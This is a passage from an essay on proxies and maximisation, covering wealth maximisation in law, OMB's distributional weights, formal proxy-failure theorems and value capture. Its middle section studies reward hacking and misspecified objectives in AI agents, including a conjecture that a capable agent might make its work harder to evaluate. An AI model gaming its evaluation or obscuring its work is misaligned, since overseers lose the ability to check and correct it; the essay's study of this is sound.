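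A defender could claim that maximising wealth yields more of every good, so that one row of the table is best in every column and nobody needs to weigh one column against another. This claim has some merit over long periods. Suppose maximising wealth raises growth from 2% to 2.2% a year. After a century, society would be about 22% richer than it would otherwise have been, and even the poorest people might have more than redistribution would have given them.

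But growth can do this only for goods that depend on how much people have. Inequality depends on how they divide it, and can stay the same or get worse while everyone's income doubles. A redistributive policy will do better on equality unless it backfires and makes incomes less equal. So this defender can answer Dworkin's argument only by leaving equality out of the mix of goods, and must still provide the evidence about growth.

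A more modest defender might say that maximising wealth leaves the mix of goods to chance, as would any other rule that judges could follow. Judges who weighed welfare, inequality and merit in every case would also produce a mix that nobody could forecast. Without such forecasts, the defender can't show that maximising wealth does better, and Dworkin can't show that it does worse. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it only produces a tie. A tie could justify keeping a rule that is cheaper to apply and easier for people to plan around, but it could not establish that maximising wealth yields more of the target goods.

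The modest defence also covers only judges. A government can change the distribution of income much more directly, by changing taxes and benefits, and if it does, the courts don't need to change the mix themselves.

### Posner's pituitary extract

Posner came to defend wealth as something close to a false target. In 1985 he argued that aiming directly at happiness is self-defeating, although he knew that wealth and happiness can diverge. His example of the divergence is a scarce and expensive pituitary extract that makes children grow. A poor family's child will be a dwarf without it, while a rich family's child will reach a normal height anyway but would be a few inches taller with it. The rich family will pay more, so society is wealthier if the rich child gets the extract, even though the extract would create more happiness in the poor family.

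An official who cared about happiness would give the extract to the poor family. But if officials do this regularly, companies will expect the government to take their products and give them to whoever would enjoy them most, so they will make less. People will also put effort into appearing needy. There may soon be less of everything to hand out, including the extract.

This is a good argument for letting companies sell what they make, but it doesn't show that the poor child should go without. The government could leave the market alone and give the family money to buy the extract. Posner himself conceded that wealth is an incomplete guide to what a society should do. The strong claim is consistent with this if it applies only to certain decisions, such as those judges make, and someone else makes the rest.

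### Courts for efficiency, taxes for distribution

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, both of Harvard Law School, made the best-known case for such a division of labour in the 1990s. They argued that courts should choose efficient rules, roughly those that maximise wealth, and that the government should redistribute through taxes and benefits. Their reason was that redistributing through legal rules is more expensive, not that redistribution is unimportant.

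Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, explains why legal rules that help the poor, including those made by courts, usually discourage work, just as taxes do. People work partly for what the extra income will do for them. If a rule helps people with low incomes more than people with high incomes, earning more brings a smaller improvement, and some people will work a little less. Economists call the resulting loss of resources deadweight loss. A rule can have this effect even if it doesn't mention income. One of Hemel's examples is a limit on ozone, which may help poorer people more because richer people are more likely to have central air conditioning and keep their windows shut in summer.

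A legal rule that favours the poor therefore discourages work much as a tax does, and it also interferes with the rule's original purpose. Suppose a court can choose between two rules for accidents (these numbers are also invented). The efficient rule leaves a rich group with $1,000 and a poor group with $200. The other rule makes rich people pay poor victims more than the harm they caused. It moves $100 to the poor group, but the rich group also loses $20 by working less and $15 by taking pointless precautions. The rich group ends up with $865 and the poor group with $300.

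The government could instead keep the efficient rule and tax the rich group by $100. The rich group would still lose $20 by working less, but it would have no reason to take the pointless precautions, so it would end up with $880 and the poor group with $300. The poor group would have the same as before and the rich group would have $15 more, which the two could share.

This is a much better answer to the argument about the mix than anything in Posner. An efficient rule with a suitable tax can achieve any distribution of income that a biased rule could, with something left over. Kaplow and Shavell therefore don't have to say which distribution is best or predict which one the courts will produce. People who disagree completely about how much inequality to accept can all agree to use taxes to reach the level they prefer.

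The economist Yew-Kwang Ng reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s from explicitly utilitarian premises. Ng thinks that happiness is what ultimately matters, and that an extra dollar usually adds more to a poor person's happiness than to a rich person's. He still argued that in any particular policy "a dollar is a dollar", whoever gets it, because favouring the poor in each policy would waste resources that could have reached them through the tax system. His position is a very clear example of the strong claim, because he sees wealth purely as a means to welfare but thinks that everyone except the people who set taxes and benefits should maximise it.

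### What if nobody redistributes?

Dworkin objects that the legislature might not impose the tax, and a court can't force it to. If wealth is an ingredient, it improves nothing until someone uses it. Without the tax, the efficient rule leaves the groups with $1,000 and $200. The poor group would have had $300 under the other rule, and the $880 and $300 split that the tax would have produced doesn't help it. The Kaldor–Hicks test has the same weakness, because it doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers.

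A defender can reply that legislatures respond to the distribution they see. Suppose legislators are satisfied with $200 for the poor group. If a court moves $100 to that group, legislators may cut the group's benefits by $100, and the ruling will have wasted $15 on precautions without making the group better off. But legislators who adjusted so readily would also step in when an efficient ruling made the poor worse off. If they don't react to rulings at all, the efficient ruling harms the poor group and the biased ruling helps it. Whether the division of labour works therefore depends on how legislatures behave, and a judge has less reason to trust that division in a country whose legislature has been deadlocked for years.

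Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, argues that efficient rules tend to favour the rich, so courts can't count on their rulings' effects on the poor to cancel out over many cases. Maximising wealth means giving a thing to whoever will pay most for it, and rich people can pay more for nearly everything. If a city can fund one park, and a rich district would pay $2 million for it while a poor district would pay $500,000, the efficient choice is to build it in the rich district. The same goes for the next park and the library. Each choice leaves the poor district a little further behind, and over twenty choices the gap can become large unless someone corrects the overall imbalance.

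The theory has limits even if the legislature does its job. Hemel points out that some benefits are correlated with income but don't depend on it. Taller people earn more on average, but earning more doesn't make anyone taller. A rule that reduced legroom on aircraft and lowered fares would therefore help shorter people, who are poorer on average, without giving anyone a reason to work less. Taxes also redistribute only money. If a series of efficient rulings puts every noisy factory next to poor families, taxes can fund compensation for the noise but can't make their homes quiet. Paying Agatha, the novelist, for the loss of her freedom would be even worse.

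I think the division of labour is still the best argument for letting judges maximise wealth, at least in disputes where only money is at stake and the legislature has some record of redistributing. That covers a great deal of commercial law, but not everything Posner wanted it to cover.

### Weighting dollars by income

US government agencies have had to choose between these views. Before they issue a major regulation, they have to estimate its costs and benefits, following guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) called Circular A-4. Agencies have traditionally added up the dollars without considering who gains or loses them, which is close to maximising wealth in Posner's sense.

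In November 2023 OMB revised the circular to let agencies count a dollar for more if it goes to someone poorer. An agency could multiply the costs and benefits of each income group by a distributional weight:

weight = (group's income / median income)^−1.4

The exponent of 1.4 describes how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not*, calculates the resulting weights, assuming a median household income of $75,000. A household on $25,000 has a third of the median income, so its weight is 3 to the power of 1.4, or about 4.7. The weight is 1 at the median, 0.25 at $200,000, just under 0.1 at $400,000 and less than 0.03 at $1 million.

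The weights can reverse a decision. Suppose the poor family in Posner's example has an income of $25,000 and would pay $5,000 for the extract, while the rich family has an income of $400,000 and would pay $40,000. The extract is worth eight times as much to the rich family without weights, but with them it is worth about $23,300 to the poor family and $3,800 to the rich one. The weights would also let a regulation pass if it cost median households $100 and benefited households on $25,000 by only $22.

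Viscusi thinks policies like this are a wasteful way to help people. He imagines a household with an income of $25,000 and a house also worth $25,000. The weights raise the value of the house to $116,400, so the government might spend nearly that much on protecting it from floods. If it paid the owner $70,700 instead, the owner would make a profit of $45,700 and the people bearing the cost would save the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell make the same argument about accident rules, and Viscusi's version has the same weakness. An agency that writes flood rules may have no power to make such a payment, in which case the owner gets either protection or nothing.

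The choice of 1.4 also matters a great deal. A household on $25,000 would have a weight of 3 if OMB had chosen 1, and 9 if it had chosen 2. Viscusi objects that the formula also assumes that everyone's welfare responds to income in the same way and that society wants to maximise total welfare, and he doubts that most Americans would agree. The past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis unanimously opposed the weights. But Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could use weights, and that leaving them out biases decisions against people on lower incomes.

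An unweighted total still makes an assumption about how much a dollar is worth to different people. It gives everyone a weight of 1, which measures welfare correctly only if a dollar does as much for a millionaire as for someone who can't pay the rent. Few people, if any, believe this, and Ng doesn't. The better argument against weights is that taxes can redistribute money at a lower cost. A weighted total also leaves out reward for merit and any concern about inequality beyond its effect on total welfare, even though it accounts for money mattering more to the poor.

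Hemel objects instead that OMB counted the benefits of redistribution but ignored its deadweight loss. He shows how agencies could include that loss using a method from tax economics. In an example with made-up figures, a regulation favours people on low incomes and so has the same effect on work as raising a tax rate from 30% to 31%. People keep 69 cents of each extra dollar instead of 70, or about 1.4% less. If their taxable income falls by 0.25% for every 1% fall in what they keep, someone on $100,000 will earn about $357 less and pay about $107 less tax. That lost revenue measures the deadweight loss, and the agency can compare it with what the poor gain.

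Agencies had little time to try any of this. The new circular was to apply to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2023). Five weeks later, the Federal Register (2025) published an executive order from President Trump directing OMB to revoke the circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Viscusi had predicted that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop the weights.

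OMB withdrew the 2023 version of Circular A-4, and the 2003 version appears to be still in force in late 2026. In 2023 OMB had also put the same weights into a companion document, Circular A-94, which covers government spending and other programmes. Robinson, writing after the withdrawal, noted that OMB had not rescinded the new A-94. So for a time at least, the government's guidance allowed weights when an agency spent money but not when it regulated.

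The current dispute is about rules whose whole purpose is to move money. Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, objects that agencies must do a formal cost-benefit analysis even for rules about taxes, Social Security and food assistance. These analyses count the net benefit of a transfer as zero, because one side's gain cancels the other's loss, so only the paperwork costs remain. In 2024 the Treasury announced several measures against a form of tax avoidance by large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one of them, its analysis counted a single economic effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs, and left out the lost tax revenue.

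Leiserson wants to exempt such rules from the requirement, and Kaplow and Shavell's argument gives a good reason to do so. Courts and regulators can ignore distribution only because taxes and benefits can adjust it. Congress sets the tax rates, but agencies write many of the rules that determine how much the government collects and who receives it. If those rules also have to pass a test that ignores who gets the money, the test will count against the redistribution that was supposed to justify ignoring distribution in other rules.

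## Two goods, one of them counted: a mathematical model

With some proxies, the mix of goods that maximising produces is easy to predict in the long run, although Dworkin objected that nobody could predict the mix that maximising wealth would produce. There will be as little as possible of every good the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves this for a simple model in which a person gives a robot an incomplete account of what matters. The proof doesn't depend on who or what does the maximising, and Neth also applies the model to publication counts and national income.

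### How the model works

The model describes the world as a list of how much there is of each good that matters, such as happiness and beauty. A formula called the true value function turns this list into a single number that measures how good the world is. More of any good is better if the others stay the same. Each good has a lower bound, which is the smallest amount of it there can be.

Resources are limited, and more of any good always requires more resources. Past some point, people can get more of one good only by giving up some of another. A combination of goods is feasible if the resources and the lower bounds allow it.

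The proxy depends on only some of the goods, and it rises with each of those. Someone changes the world step by step, staying within the feasible combinations of goods, until the proxy is as high as it can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the steps. They prove that if the process settles at some state, every good left out of the proxy is at its lower bound there.

To prove this, suppose the proxy measures happiness but not beauty, and has reached its maximum while beauty is still above its minimum. Reducing beauty slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Using those resources to produce slightly more happiness would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum. The same reasoning applies to any other uncounted good above its minimum.

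This argument doesn't depend on what is truly valuable, so, as Neth points out, it also covers some proxies that are only correlated with the goods. Suppose people care only about x but maximise y, because the two have usually been correlated. If x and y compete for resources, maximising y will reduce x to its minimum. This may be one reason correlations disappear when somebody relies on them.

For the same reason, the theorem alone can't show that maximising the proxy is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Whether it is suboptimal depends on how much the uncounted goods are worth and what people get in exchange for them.

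### Happiness and beauty

Neth works through an example with x units of happiness and y units of beauty. True value is x + y, and neither good can fall below zero. The resources allow any combination where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a good takes twice as many resources as the one before. Going from 0 to 1 unit of happiness takes 1 unit of resources, while going from 3 to 4 takes 8. Dividing the resources evenly therefore gives the highest true value. With 10 units of resources for each good, x and y are both about 3.32, and true value is about 6.64.

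Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise happiness alone and beauty ends at zero. Under the formula, zero beauty still uses 1 unit of resources (2^0 = 1), which leaves 19 for happiness. Happiness, x, is then about 4.25, and so is true value.

What happens on the way depends on the starting point and the route. Suppose people start with 3 units of each good, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. They first use the spare 4 to increase happiness, and then begin to give up beauty.

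| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All beauty given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Happiness, the proxy, rises at every stage, but true value rises only while there are spare resources. Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, giving up the next adds 0.17, and giving up the last adds 0.08, so each exchange would look like an improvement to someone who considered only happiness.

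If people start with 2 units of each good instead, true value begins at 4. They have more spare resources, and using them raises happiness to 4 and true value to 6. Giving up beauty then brings true value down to 5.17 and finally to 4.25. This is still slightly higher than at the start, so people who compared only the start and the end would conclude that maximising happiness had worked, although they had been much better off before they began giving up beauty.

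The theorem determines where the process ends, but not whether true value rises first. If people started from 3 units of each good and gave up beauty from the beginning, moving in a straight line to the same end point, true value would fall all the way, from 6 to 5.12 at the midpoint and 4.25 at the end.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a larger example, a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. True value is highest, at 20, when each of the four is 5.

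Suppose the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a true value of 18. If the designers maximise revenue plus engagement, they end with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two goods, which lowers the true value to 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level, whichever two of the four goods the proxy counts.

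### When the loss has no limit

In these examples the damage stops when the uncounted goods reach zero. Suppose instead that beauty could fall as low as −100, which might stand for extreme ugliness. People who maximised happiness would lower beauty all the way to −100, even though this would raise happiness by only 0.07, from 4.25 to 4.32. True value would fall to about −95.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If we ignore the lower bounds for the moment, their condition is that, for any level of value, the states that the resources allow and that are worth at least that much form a compact set. Roughly, a compact set includes its edges and doesn't go on for ever in any direction. Anyone who keeps moving in one direction will therefore either run out of resources or fall below the chosen level of value.

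If this condition holds, maximising any proxy that leaves out at least one good will eventually take true value below any chosen level, however low, provided an uncounted good has a low enough lower bound. The theorem also shows that if the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a good's sensitivity as the value that a little more of the good adds, divided by the resources needed to provide it. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as people get more of each good, the condition holds, given some further assumptions about how the goods' values and resource requirements add up. Adding value through the counted goods takes more and more resources, until the gains are no longer worth what people give up for them.

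The website example doesn't really illustrate an unlimited loss, although the paper presents it as meeting the theorem's conditions. Its resource limit applies to the squares of the amounts of each good, so −7 of a good would use as many resources as 7. Pushing diversity below zero would not free any resources, and someone maximising revenue and engagement would have no reason to do it.

### Does it end up worse than it started?

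Neth raises two objections to this theorem as an account of proxy failure. One is that the theorem is too weak, because it implies a loss only if an uncounted good can fall far enough, which may not be possible. The compactness condition holds in the happiness and beauty example, but people who start with 2 units of each still end up better off, because beauty can't go below zero.

In another of his examples, the condition holds and nothing goes wrong. Suppose happiness takes eight times as many resources as before, so that the limit is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, and beauty is worth twice as much as happiness. If people maximise beauty alone, they end with no happiness and 3.58 units of beauty. That is also the best state they could have reached, because the resources needed to produce any happiness would add more value if used for beauty.

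He also objects that the condition excludes reasonable views about value, such as the common view that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state can be worth less than some minimum, then every state that the resources allow is in the set of states worth at least that minimum. These states extend downwards without limit when we ignore the lower bounds, so the set isn't compact.

To show how little this has to do with proxy failure, Neth replaces x + y with a formula that squeezes the same values into the range from 0 to 1:

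value = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)).

The best state is now worth 0.9987, the start with 3 units of each is worth 0.9975, and the end without beauty is worth 0.9859. The ranking is unchanged, so people would make all the same choices and end up below where they started, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

He therefore proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every feasible state with the highest true value has more than the minimum of at least one uncounted good. Maximising the proxy reduces all the uncounted goods to their minimum, so it can't lead to the best state if Minimal Balance holds. The happiness and beauty example meets this condition, since the best state has 3.32 units of beauty.

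Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing goods to people bargaining over a fixed amount of money. A proxy is like a settlement that only some of them negotiated. It would be strange if the best settlement for everyone gave nothing to the people left out of the negotiation. But this comparison assumes that there is a serious case for producing every uncounted good, and some goods may require too many resources or matter too little.

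Missing the best possible state is also a weak complaint, because hardly anyone ever reaches it. People who start with 2 units of each good gain from maximising happiness even though Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that people start with more than the minimum of some uncounted good, and that every feasible state with only the minimum of that good is worse than the start. If it holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

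In the example, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds if people start with some beauty and a true value above 4.25. It holds for those who start with 3 units of each good, but not for those who start with 2 of each.

Neither condition needs a precise scale of value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, while Actual Balance depends on which states are better than others, and someone can accept it without being able to rank every pair. For example, a department can be sure that a large number of worthless papers would be worse than its present output without a formula for the value of research.

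However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the uncounted goods will fall to their minimum, we only have to add that such a state is worse than the present one. The mathematics doesn't show that this is true of any actual department or country. To find out, we have to ask whether it now has some uncounted good whose loss no feasible gain in the counted goods could make up for.

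Neth thinks the answer will often be yes, because the world is already somewhat well-rounded and things are usually the way they are for some reason. This argument is more convincing for people who are doing fairly well. A department that already publishes little and has few original ideas may have much less to lose.

### Measuring the loss

A proxy may still be worth using if finding out what matters would take too much effort. Neth defines two measures of loss to compare that effort with the damage done by using the proxy.

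Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state where the proxy is highest. In the example this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40 when calculated from the unrounded values. People should find out the true value function and maximise it if they can do so while giving up less than 2.40 in value. If they would have to give up more, maximising happiness would be the better of these two options.

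Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state where the proxy is highest. It is 1.75 for people who start with 3 units of each good. For people who start with 2 units of each, it is −0.25, which means they gain from maximising the proxy. Minimal Balance guarantees that ideal proxy loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees that actual proxy loss is positive. Ideal loss is never smaller than actual loss, because the starting state can't be better than the best state.

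Both measures assume that people raise the proxy as far as they can. If they start with 3 units of each and stop when the spare resources run out, their true value is 6.58, only 0.06 below the best state. Nearly all of the 2.40 therefore comes from continuing after that point. But happiness keeps rising, so they can't tell from the proxy alone when to stop.

### A proxy that does no harm

In one of Neth's cases, maximising the proxy also maximises true value. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If neither good can fall below zero, people end with none of x and 5 units of y, which gives a true value of 10, the highest feasible.

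A unit of x and a unit of y always take the same resources here, and y is always worth twice as much. People therefore gain whenever they give up x for y, however little x they have left. If x could fall to −10, they would end with 15 units of y and a true value of 20. The uncounted good falls to its minimum, as the theorem requires, but people are better off as a result.

This case differs from happiness and beauty because returns don't diminish. Maximising the proxy also gives the best result only if the proxy counts the right good. If x were worth twice as much as y, people who maximised y would still end with 5 units of y and no x, but this would be worth 5, while the best state would be worth 10. A defender of single-minded maximisation therefore needs to argue that the counted good remains the better use of resources even when there is a great deal of it and very little of anything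 else.

### What the model leaves out

The theorems describe where the process ends but not how soon it gets there. Neth notes that working out how quickly true value falls would require much stronger assumptions about the steps. A department that pushes gently for more papers may never come close to losing all originality. Showing that a particular proxy is already doing harm therefore requires evidence about how far people have pushed it.

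The proof also requires every good to compete for resources, so that having less of one always allows more of another. But in practice some goods help produce others. Suppose a department that holds y hours of seminars a week can publish up to 4 + y − y²/4 papers a year. Without seminars it can publish 4 papers. With 2 hours it can publish 5, because people find their mistakes earlier. With 4 hours it can publish only 4 papers again, because seminars take time from writing.

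A head of department who cared only about papers would keep 2 hours of seminars, because any more would reduce the number of papers. If an hour of seminars is worth as much as a paper, the best choice is 4 hours and 4 papers, worth 8, while the head's choice of 2 hours and 5 papers is worth 7. Maximising a proxy therefore preserves some of an uncounted good that helps to raise it, but not always enough.

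The most important limitation for the dispute about wealth is that the resources are fixed. Defenders of wealth often say that it gives a society more resources for everything else. Suppose x is wealth and y is some other good, with the same costs and values as happiness and beauty, and that pursuing wealth for long enough increases a society's resources from 20 to 101. Even with none of y, the society would have a true value of 6.64, as much as the best mix it could have had before. If it then divided its resources evenly between the two goods, true value would be about 11.3.

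Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems neither refute nor prove this argument, because they compare only states that are feasible with the same resources. But wealth may not increase resources fivefold, and a society that keeps maximising wealth will never switch to the even division. The theorem applies again to the larger set of possibilities, so y would remain at its minimum however rich the society became.

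The basic model also has no uncertainty, and nobody in it tries to game the proxy. True value changes only because someone is maximising the proxy. In real life, a flood or a war may reduce true value at the same time, and it can be hard to tell how much of the damage came from maximising the proxy.

### Counting everything, but with the wrong weights

One possible remedy is to make the proxy count every good. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that do this but weight the goods wrongly. Maximising such a proxy at least leads to a state where nobody can get more of one good without losing some of another. But there are many such states, some much worse than others, and any of them can result, depending on the proxy.

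Their example is a restaurant run by an AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With some weightings of the two, the agent will buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

In the happiness and beauty example, including a good with roughly the right weight is much better than leaving it out. If people maximise 2x + y instead of x + y, they end with 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. The true value is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible. If they maximise 4x + y, the true value is 6. They give up all beauty only if they weight happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty.

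A proxy can also agree with true value in almost every state and still lead to disaster. In another of the paper's examples, an agent controls two railway switches. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1, an agent that maximises the proxy will cause the crash.

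Cross and colleagues prove that something similar is possible in worlds that vary continuously, however rarely the proxy disagrees with true value. But they prove only that such proxies exist, and don't estimate how likely anyone is to end up with one. They also point out that the ones they construct are unnatural.

### An agent that still cares a little

The original model assumes that the maximiser ignores the uncounted goods completely. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, relax this assumption. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of its work. It responds partly to an evaluation that covers only some of these aspects and partly to what its employer wants. They prove that the agent will put too little effort into the aspects that the evaluation misses, though it may still put in some.

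Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally important aspects of a task, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort put into it. An even split gives a total quality of 14.1. If the agent cares only about the evaluated aspect, it will put all 100 units there, for a total of 10. If it cares half as much about the unevaluated aspect as about the evaluated one, it will split its effort 80 to 20, for a total of 13.4, which avoids most of the loss.

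This version also gives more support to the argument that growth helps everything. If the agent's effort increases to 400 units, it will put 80 into the unevaluated aspect, more than the 50 that aspect would have received from an even split of the original 100. Both aspects improve, although the agent still favours the evaluated one.

Wang and Huang conjecture that this stops being true if the agent is capable enough. It might then use some of its resources to make its work harder to evaluate, and becoming even more capable could make its employer worse off. They offer only a partial argument for this.

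### How much pressure is too much?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a designer may have to give a very capable agent an enormous amount of information to make it safe for the agent to maximise a fixed proxy. The designer has to identify an acceptable outcome and, since that outcome may be unattainable, many alternatives. If any particular outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the designer has to identify about a million outcomes.

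The paper's main theorem assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. This makes the designer's task harder than it usually is, because similar outcomes tend to have similar value. The paper has another version in which outcomes are grouped and those in the same group have the same value. This can reduce the information needed, but the paper argues that it would probably still be too much in practice.

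Less ambitious maximising needs much less information. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that can depart only a limited amount from what it would have done without instructions. They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that even a tiny amount of information about what the designer wants can be enough to improve on that default behaviour if the pressure on the proxy is low enough. This doesn't guarantee that every proxy is useful in moderation, because the proxy must also be suitable.

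El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work on very large errors leaves out the competition for resources. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the same question without the usual assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal. They find that if very large values of both are rare enough, a relation between them doesn't change the effect of optimising the proxy hard. They also give an example with more frequent large errors, in which optimising the proxy too hard harms the goal.

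### Rewarding the means as well as the end

A proxy may also fail by counting something it should leave out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a small reward for reaching a stage on the way to a goal.

 

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100, but an agent that reaches it must then spend 99 periods in an ordinary state worth nothing. Pursuing the goal repeatedly brings an average of about 1 per period. Now suppose the proxy also gives a reward of 5 for every period spent at the stage before the goal. An agent that maximises the proxy will stay at that stage, collect 5 per period and never reach the goal.

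*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that even a small reward of this kind can have this effect when the goal is valuable but takes a very long time to reach again. The size of the reward matters less than how it compares with the goal's average value per period. If the agent could reach the goal every 10 periods, it would average 10 per period, and a reward of 5 for waiting would not make it stay. This is the same mistake as adding the value of a treatment to the value of the paper that led to it, except that here it changes what the agent does.

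## Money and scores in one person's life

An agent that earns a small reward for waiting near its goal may never reach it. Aristotle thought many people pursue money in a similar way. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he looks for the good that we want for its own sake and for whose sake we want everything else. He rejects wealth as that good because it is only useful for getting something else. This doesn't make money bad or unimportant, but even someone who needs a lot of it still has to work out what to do with it.

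### Aristotle and Mill

In the *Politics*, Aristotle distinguishes two ways of getting wealth. One is part of running a household and stops when the household has enough food, tools and other supplies. The other aims at money itself and never stops. In his view, every craft pursues its end without limit but needs only a limited amount of its means. A doctor, for example, tries to make patients as healthy as possible but doesn't give them as much medicine as possible.

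He also explains why people go wrong. Some are anxious to stay alive and give little thought to living well. Their desire for life has no limit, so they want unlimited means to it. Others think that living well consists of physical pleasures, which cost money. Both may end up using all their abilities to get rich, even courage, which is meant to keep people steady in danger, and medicine, which is meant to produce health.

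Money has more uses than medicine. A household can have all the medicine it needs, but someone who wants to build hospitals can always use another million dollars. Aristotle's principle allows for this, because under it the amount of money that is enough depends on what the money is for. Anyone who claims to need more therefore has to be able to name a use for it.

John Stuart Mill was more sympathetic to people who want money for itself. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861) he tries to show that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. Some people seem to desire virtue for its own sake, so he explains how virtue can be part of their happiness by comparing it to money. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people want to have it more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while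 their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill concludes that money has become part of what they mean by happiness, so that having it makes them happy and failing to get it makes them unhappy.

People who come to value money for its own sake may be making a mistake, or what is good for them may have changed. Suppose a miser enjoys counting a million dollars in banknotes that he will never spend, and the government then cancels the notes. If he loses all interest in them, he probably cared about what they could buy. If he still enjoys counting them, he has become something like a coin collector. The test isn't conclusive, because Korsgaard's distinction allows that someone can value a thing for its own sake but only on the condition that it is useful. In both cases, though, his pleasure was real while it lasted, and a utilitarian like Mill has to include it in what was good for him.

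So Mill describes a real change in what makes a person happy, but this doesn't mean the person should get as much money as possible. Suppose another year of work would give a rich man 2 units of pleasure from watching his savings grow, but deprive him of 5 units from time with his grandchildren. He would be wrong to keep working, however sincerely he loves money. Mill's wording also allows that the person may be mistaken, since he writes that possessing money makes a person happy, or that the person thinks it would. Mill doesn't treat every acquired desire as equally good either, since he adds that the love of money often makes people harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes them a blessing.

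### The holiday and the step counter

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a similar change that happens with numbers of all kinds. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) tells the story of one of Nguyen's relatives, who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But both friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided walking mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than anything else they cared about, and they had no similar number for friendship.

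Value capture happens when someone has rich, subtle or still developing values, and a simplified version from outside, usually a number, comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to that person. Their stated values may not change. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and wisdom, but judge each of her papers by how often it is cited and write more like the ones that were cited often. Neth explains value capture as proxy failure inside one person's life, with the step count as the proxy and the opera as one of the goods it doesn't measure.

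People who respond to incentives can look the same from outside even when their motives differ. A student who wants to reform immigration law may choose a highly ranked law school because employers and politicians care about rankings, but may still accept a lower-ranked school for better training in activism. Nguyen relies on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among law school applicants after a magazine began ranking American law schools. Most of these applicants seemed to care about the rank directly, and assumed they should aim for the "best" school on the list. Before the rankings, choosing a school had often made students think about what they wanted from a legal career.

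Nguyen had a similar experience. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he entered philosophy because he loved strange questions about the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned to care about journal and department rankings. He began writing technical papers that bored him, even though he had given up much better-paid careers for a job that made sense only if he loved it.

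### Nguyen's two complaints

Nguyen's first complaint is that captured values are too narrow. A Fitbit doesn't register the calm of paddling across a lake or the company of a sports team, because its makers need something that a cheap device can count the same way for everyone. Institutions have the same need. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, each enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor land, so only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so it is much easier to administer from far away but less informative about whether a family can live on it. Numbers that work across a large institution lose this kind of detail, so better design can't completely solve the problem.

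Screen time has the same weakness. *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about Nguyen's work, reports that his screen time shot up in a week when he was reading two translations of Kant on a tablet. His son might watch silly videos or construct elaborate buildings in Minecraft, and the device counts the minutes the same way.

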